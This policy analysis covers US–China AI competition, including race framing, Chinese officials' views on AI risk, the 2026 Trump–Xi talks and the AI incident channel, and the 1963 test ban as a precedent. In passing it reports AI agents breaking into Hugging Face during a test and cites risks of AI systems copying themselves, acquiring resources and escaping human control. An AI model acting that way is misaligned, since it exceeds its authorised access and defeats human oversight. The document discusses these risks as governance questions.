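Little work of this kind has followed. The most relevant recent tests are the focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), where participants turned a dial as they listened to messages about AI risk. Some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so they saw the rivalry as a reason to negotiate. The groups were small and had no random assignment, so their results shouldn't be reported as percentages.

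### Whether leaders respond like the public

Political scientists often object that experiments on ordinary people can't show how leaders behave. Kertzer examined this in 2022 by collecting experiments run on both political elites and the public, which yielded 162 pairs of results. The effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 pairs, or 12%.

Kertzer's finding that leaders and the public respond similarly in experiments is weaker support for applying public experiments to leaders than it seems. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) confirmed the finding but pointed out that most of the experiments had hardly moved anyone, and two groups will look alike if a message affects neither. Only 30 of the treatments had a clear effect on elites, and in 19 of those (63%) the public responded differently.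 This figure probably overstates the gap, because picking out the treatments that seemed to move elites also picks out cases where chance exaggerated the effect. The truth is somewhere between leaders responding just like the public and leaders responding differently most of the time, which is a wide range.

Leaders also decide in groups, and groups may be worse at recognising that a rival has changed. In another experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, published in 2025, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less in response to new information. If a group of officials starts by assuming that China is determined to win, a Chinese concession would have to be unusually large to change their view.

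No published experiment seems to have measured what the race framing itself does to officials' judgement of catastrophic AI risk. A researcher could give every official the same facts about American and Chinese models and tell half the officials that these facts show who is winning a race. All the officials would then estimate China's capabilities, say how much risk of catastrophe they would accept, and respond to an offer of mutual inspections. IST has already asked officials about acceptable risk, so a second survey could randomise the wording at almost no extra cost.

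Even that would capture only a single exposure. Officials have been hearing about the race from colleagues, companies and presidents for nearly ten years, and nobody knows how that repetition has affected them. One more sentence about it might have no effect on people who have already absorbed the idea.

### Whether alarm feeds racing

People who warn governments that AI could overpower humanity risk convincing leaders that their country must have it first. Some members of Congress who expect very powerful AI already seem to worry only that China will get it first.

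The standard example is the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard had realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible in uranium and feared that Germany would use it. He and other émigré physicists drafted the letter to warn President Franklin Roosevelt of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and they noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt that October. Roosevelt set up a committee, and within six years the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs.

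The warning helped to start a weapons programme, but slowly. The committee's first grant for experiments was $6,000. The programme became serious only in the second half of 1941, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. The scientists' judgement, based on their calculations, seems to have influenced the government more than the fame of the person who signed the warning.

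The letter is also an odd example of a warning that backfired, because Szilard and Einstein were asking for most of what happened. Szilard wanted the government to secure uranium supplies, speed up research and stay in contact with the physicists. Both men feared a German bomb, and an American programme was a reasonable response to that. Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake, but added that the danger of a German bomb partly justified it.

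Keeping quiet about a dangerous technology can also start a race. Szilard's other precaution was to urge physicists outside Germany to stop publishing their work on uranium, and by 1940 most had agreed. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the subject had vanished from Western journals, inferred that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

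In March 1945 Einstein signed another letter to Roosevelt, introducing Szilard, who wanted to warn the president about an arms race with the Soviet Union. Roosevelt died on 12 April, apparently without having read it. By then the Manhattan Project had its own factories, generals and schedule, and the letter probably would not have stopped it.

A warning about superintelligence presents the technology as both powerful and dangerous to whoever builds it, and its net effect on leaders depends on which part they believe. In the worked game, a country will accept more risk in order to race if victory becomes more valuable, while a higher chance of catastrophe favours restraint. In 1939, by contrast, few people feared that an atomic bomb would harm its owner.

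The limited evidence fits this distinction. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people who were more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about China taking the lead. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. Neither survey shows cause and effect, and being familiar with ChatGPT is very different from believing in superintelligence. The 2018 experiment did test cause and effect, and its text about losing control of military AI, if anything, reduced support for an arms build-up.

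Some of the officials behind Biden's chip controls had worked on catastrophic risk and still chose to compete harder. Fear of AI can push a leader to compete harder or to hold back, depending on how careful they expect the rival to be.

People who brief officials can still choose their evidence with the race framing in mind. A demonstration that a model is very good at hacking gives an official a reason to restrict it, but also a reason to want it before China has it. Evidence that developers can't make a model do what they intend gives much less reason to want it, because a military has little use for a weapon it can't control.

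## What Chinese leaders think, and whether rivals can agree

An American president who comes to fear AI still has to guess, with little evidence, what Xi Jinping will do about it. Nobody seems to have published a survey of Chinese officials like the one IST ran in the United States, and members of China's legislature don't discuss their fears at televised hearings. Outsiders rely mostly on speeches, official documents, warnings from well-connected scientists, and the rules Beijing imposes on Chinese companies.

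### What Xi and other officials have said

In April 2023 the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, told officials to develop general AI and guard against its dangers. The Chinese term for "general AI" can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so the instruction is poor evidence that Beijing had decided to build AGI. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Much of his speech was about chips, basic software and getting AI into industry.

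The word "safety" is also ambiguous in translation, because the Chinese *anquan* means both safety and security. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, note that a party decision of July 2024 called for "AI safety oversight systems". An official could carry out that instruction by policing deepfakes of politicians, without considering whether an AI system might escape human control.

Xi became more specific in 2026. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that he spoke of "loss of control" in July, and that a senior official at China's internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the break-ins by American models. In Washington that September, Xi said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. The state news agency Xinhua reported much the same message from Xi's November meeting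 with Trump in Shenzhen, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, finds no Chinese political leader or company founder who describes AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the way Sam Altman did in 2015.

China's security officials seem more afraid of what Americans might do with AI. Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that people "with ulterior motives" could use it to threaten China's political and ideological security. The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* adds that Chen singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a danger to critical infrastructure. IST's American respondents also ranked misuse by adversaries as their top concern. The security establishments in both countries therefore have a similar fear about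 each other, as is typical in a security dilemma.

### A framework, some scientists and a thousand students

China's most explicit official text on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. Its list of risks includes AI systems that acquire resources by themselves, copy themselves and try to take control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidance that companies don't have to follow.

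China's binding rules address other concerns. Chan explains that companies must register most new public-facing models with the government and pass a set of tests before release, label AI-generated content, and limit how humanlike their chatbots can be. Officials mainly want to stop chatbots from giving politically unacceptable answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, harming children, or helping to start a mass movement. But China could fairly easily add a test for bioweapons or loss of control to this system, whereas the United States has only a voluntary review to which it could add one.

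Several senior Chinese scientists have talked publicly about extinction. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, raised it at the United Nations Security Council in July 2023. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 and teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio about extreme risks, including an irreversible loss of human control. Another contributor, Xue Lan, has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance, so at least one person with these worries has had an official advisory role. Xi praised Yao's teaching and research in a June 2024 letter, but that isn't evidence that Xi shares Yao's fears. The scientists' warnings do suggest that the party doesn't regard the subject as off limits.

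Survey evidence about Chinese elites is scarce. The best available comes from Corvino and Li, who surveyed 1,028 students in April 2024 at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two leading universities. Many of their graduates will be influential.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% | 12% |
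| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 26% | 61% | 14% |
| AI could pose an extinction-level threat | 17% | 64% | 19% |

The students also ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Yet when Corvino and Li asked which of AI's risks concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common answer, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The two results are compatible, since someone may think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and still consider extinction the worst thing it could do.

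In an American poll by YouGov, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Corvino and Li modelled their question on YouGov's but used a different scale, so the gap with the students' 17% may be smaller than it looks. The students also had to give their WeChat identities to be paid, which in China could have made them careful about their answers. As Corvino and Li point out, the questions about regulation and cooperation were the political ones, and the popular answers to both matched government policy. The survey also took place more than two years before the Hugging Face break-in, and a Politburo member in their sixties could easily see things differently from a student.

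### Concern, positioning or other priorities

One reading is that Xi means what he says, because a party that works so hard to control society has its own reasons to fear systems that nobody controls. Chinese state media covered the Hugging Face attack widely, and Chan sees "limited signs" that Beijing has begun to take large-scale threats more seriously. When many Chinese users installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that automates tasks on a computer, officials quickly issued a warning, though it was about data leaks and hacking rather than large-scale threats.

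Less charitably, Chinese leaders may talk about human control because it is good diplomacy. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, most of them from the Global South. China can present itself to them as the responsible power while Trump boasts about winning. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators also portrayed American interest in safety talks as weakness, saying Washington had asked for the September summit because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

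Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, takes this suspicion further. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* quotes her argument that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". Her argument implies that Beijing should have welcomed Amodei's September essay, but the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". However, Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, which was probably what Beijing objected to most. Beijing's response to a slowdown proposal without chip controls would be a better test of Cammack's theory.

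In Chan's own reading, China's leaders are mostly thinking about securing supply chains and spreading AI throughout the economy. A government plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027. Chinese companies do work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, but they have less computing power and think take-off is far away. Beijing's calm may therefore depend on take-off seeming distant. That could change quickly if Chinese companies obtained many more chips or an American laboratory took off, and it is hard to say whether China's leaders would respond with fear or ambition.

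These readings are compatible, and a government as large as China's almost certainly contains people who fit each of them. The useful evidence would be actions that Beijing has other reasons to avoid. If regulators delayed a leading Chinese model because it might escape control, even though the delay embarrassed a national champion and no foreigners were watching, concern would be by far the best explanation. Large state spending on alignment research would also suggest concern, but Corvino and Li found no major investment of that kind in 2024. If leaders were only positioning themselves, they would issue warnings only to foreign audiences and lose interest in restraint once China was ahead. If adoption is the real priority, most state money and computing power should go to using AI, with little left for enormous training runs.

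American intelligence agencies may know more about what Chinese leaders think of catastrophic AI risk than public sources reveal. In late September Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the director of national intelligence for a formal assessment of how well Xi and the party understand that risk, according to the news agency IANS.

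### From Geneva to Paris, 2024–25

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, above all on chips. They had no second meeting. The two sides had a real conflict of interest over chips, and each wanted to discuss what the other was doing wrong. The race framing contributed indirectly, since it had helped to produce the chip controls. The lack of verification doesn't explain why the talks stopped, because nobody had proposed a limit that would need checking.

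Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That September, China had declined to endorse a broader international text, agreed in Seoul, that contained a similar commitment. The Peru statement did not provide for inspections, and it is hard to imagine any that would work, since neither country will show a rival the software in its nuclear command system. The statement succeeded anyway because a government that secretly let a machine decide when to launch would be taking a terrible risk with its own survival for very little advantage. Lack of verification is therefore an obstacle only when a country would gain by breaking its promise.

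At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. The race framing explains a good deal of Washington's refusal. In his speech at the summit, Vance treated regulation as a threat to an industry that America meant to lead. The administration also disliked the statement's language for reasons unrelated to the AI race, including its emphasis on inclusion. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about the harder questions of national security. Many people suspected that Britain also wanted to please Trump, which the government denied. Distrust of China can't be the main reason for either refusal, because the statement didn't depend on anything China promised to do.

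The refusal to sign the Paris text did more harm to the mood than to safety, because the text contained little about catastrophic risk and both countries could have signed it without changing any policy.

### Letters without answers

Official contact on AI safety then stopped for two years before the governments agreed to resume it, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Officials planned the first session for September, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

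Thorbecke argues that such talks should stay separate from the economic contest, so that safety doesn't become a bargaining chip. But the two sides discussed AI within their trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", wording general enough to fit almost any diplomatic meeting that didn't break down.

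On 18 September, House Democrats called for AI diplomacy with Beijing (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). After Amodei's essay, Representative Khanna had written to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, asking them to join American laboratories in a commitment to slow down until safeguards caught up. He set a deadline of 22 September, and none of them replied.

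The next day Khanna led a House hearing on whether the two countries could reach a binding and verifiable agreement on catastrophic risk. Revell (2026), in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*, reports that Miriam Vogel, head of the non-profit EqualAI, told the hearing about simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises. If Vogel is right that effective governance doesn't slow innovation, a country can adopt it without waiting for a rival, and needs a treaty only for measures that do slow innovation.

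Khanna then wrote to the companies again. He asked whether they were working on recursive self-improvement, when they expected AGI or superintelligence, and whether they could disable a system that escaped control. He also asked how they tested models, and whether they would admit independent inspectors and join technical groups on verification. He told them that each refusal to take part only strengthened the case for a treaty between the governments.

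The companies' silence shows very little about their views on AI risk. Without Beijing's approval, a Chinese executive would be taking a considerable political risk by promising an American congressman to slow down. The companies were also behind, so they had a commercial reason to refuse, and nobody had offered them a way to check that their American competitors would slow down too. Khanna's second letter accused them of involvement in human rights abuses and of illegally copying American models, so it was unlikely to get a friendlier reply. American companies don't always answer Congress either, as Casar found with Anthropic.

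Khanna also cannot make an agreement himself, because a president has to negotiate a treaty and 67 senators have to approve it. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, was using the race as an argument against even domestic rules. The Straits Times reported his warning that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

### What Xi's visit to Washington produced

Xi's three-day visit to Washington ended on 25 September, two days after the hearing. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Separately, they agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

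The White House also listed an agreement that both leaders would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry did not confirm the agreement or adopt the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording".

An incident channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers and might well take it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no attack was under way. A phone call would help if the AI company had already told Washington what happened, so the channel depends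 on the kind of domestic reporting that Trump's task force began demanding only in October.

It also needs someone to answer. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, noted that most governments have no AI department to call. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the agreement would define an incident, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as one.

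Other hotlines between the two countries have a discouraging record. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China has tended to cut contact to show displeasure, which removes the channel when an accident would be most dangerous. Officials from the two defence departments held a first working meeting on crisis communication in early November 2026.

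The channel was possible because both sides gain from it and neither has to slow down. It needs no verification, since a country that failed to report an accident would mostly raise its own risk of retaliation. It requires a little trust, because a government could use the channel to disguise a real attack as a mistake.

#### Why it went no further

Trump explained the limits after Xi left. He said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. He put the lead at a year or more, well above the seven months Epoch AI estimated in January. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his reason for not sharing more: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

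This is an unusually clear example of race framing affecting a decision. Supporters of racing say a long lead would allow America to slow down safely, but Trump treated the lead as a reason not to. Chan draws a different lesson, that Trump's confidence gave him room to approve talks at all, since a president who thought China was ahead might have refused even the hotline. Both readings could be right, because feeling ahead may make a leader more willing to talk but less willing to make concessions.

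David Sacks gave other reasons, saying that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His account of China is hard to reconcile with Trump's unless Beijing wants America to slow down alone, which may be what both men believe. But Sacks's objection is easier to address than Trump's. Someone who refuses because an agreement can't be checked should want research on how to check it, while better inspections would not persuade a leader who refuses because his side is winning.

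Chinese commentators ask America to go first. Before the summit, a social media account linked to state television wrote that substantive talks could begin only after Washington showed that safety rules worked on its own companies. According to Thorbecke, the same account had warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. An American concession on chips might ease that suspicion, but Greer called advanced chips "crown jewels" and kept them out of the negotiations. This conflict of interest would exist without any talk of a race, because the same chips can run a hospital or help train a model for cyberattacks, and America can't easily sell them for one purpose only.

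### Shenzhen, the Paris Call and the UN

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the main result as Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described it on television the next day: both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

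This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but how far depends on what counts as "major". A swarm of drones that picks its own targets might count as a minor operation, or as part of a major one that a human launched. Cheating would also be more tempting than with nuclear weapons, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. That makes verification much more important, and Bessent didn't mention any. The commitment was probably easy to make because generals on both sides still expect to give the orders.

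Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. Xi still greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The two governments can evidently compete and negotiate in the same week, so rivalry alone doesn't prevent an agreement.

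Wider efforts have struggled to include the countries that matter most. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). It is too early to say how governments will respond, but Washington and Beijing can each veto any Security Council action to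 enforce such a framework.

### How two rivals agreed on a test ban

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Less than a year earlier, the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. They continued to compete in almost every other way, so the treaty is some evidence that rivals can reach an agreement without first ending their race.

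Negotiators had been trying since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests, and verification was the main obstacle. Other countries can detect radioactive debris from an atmospheric explosion far away, but an underground explosion mostly produces tremors, which are easy to confuse with a small earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union, but the Soviet leadership regarded inspectors as spies. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections a year and Moscow was offering three.

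Negotiators in Moscow solved the problem by limiting the 1963 treaty to tests that each side could detect from outside. The treaty does not ban underground tests that stay contained. The negotiators finished it in less than two weeks.

Scientists had helped the effort to ban nuclear tests, but their findings had also caused distrust. In the summer of 1958, experts from the two blocs spent seven weeks in Geneva designing a network of about 170 monitoring stations. Their design persuaded both governments that a ban might be practical. American underground tests that autumn then showed that tremors were harder to identify than the experts had assumed. Soviet officials suspected a trick when the Americans presented the new data.

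Private contacts continued through the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides since 1957. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors that could reduce the need for inspectors, and the Soviet government took up the idea. But informal contact could also cause misunderstandings. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections, apparently because American officials, including Kennedy's science adviser, had given Soviet colleagues the impression that about three would be enough. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt deceived.

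In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts like these mattered most when they reached Soviet scientists who could talk to the leadership. It was hard to get a new idea to the top of such a centralised state, but one that got there could quickly become policy. China today is similar in this respect, so people like Yao and Xue are potentially valuable. In March 2024 Yao joined Bengio and other scientists in Beijing to draw up red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. American fears of espionage can also weaken these contacts, because a US researcher who remembers the China Initiative might hesitate to join such a group.

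The test ban did more for public health than for arms control. It sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States kept testing underground and carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. China and France didn't sign, and China exploded its first bomb 14 months later. A treaty that limited only the largest AI training runs could have a similar weakness, because developers might turn to methods that are harder to monitor.

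Fallout also led parents to put pressure on governments without waiting for a nuclear war, because they knew that radioactive strontium from the tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. AI has not produced comparable public pressure so far. IST's respondents favoured arms control for AI-enabled weapons but had little faith in international coordination, and without that pressure they may be right to doubt it.

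Khanna has proposed joint American and Chinese working groups in which leading scientists would develop ways to verify a future agreement. The closest precedent is the 1958 conference, where experts met five years before there was a treaty. Their early mistake about tremors is a reason to start soon and to treat the first results as provisional. American and Chinese engineers could begin testing ways to monitor a data centre now, before either president has promised to slow down.
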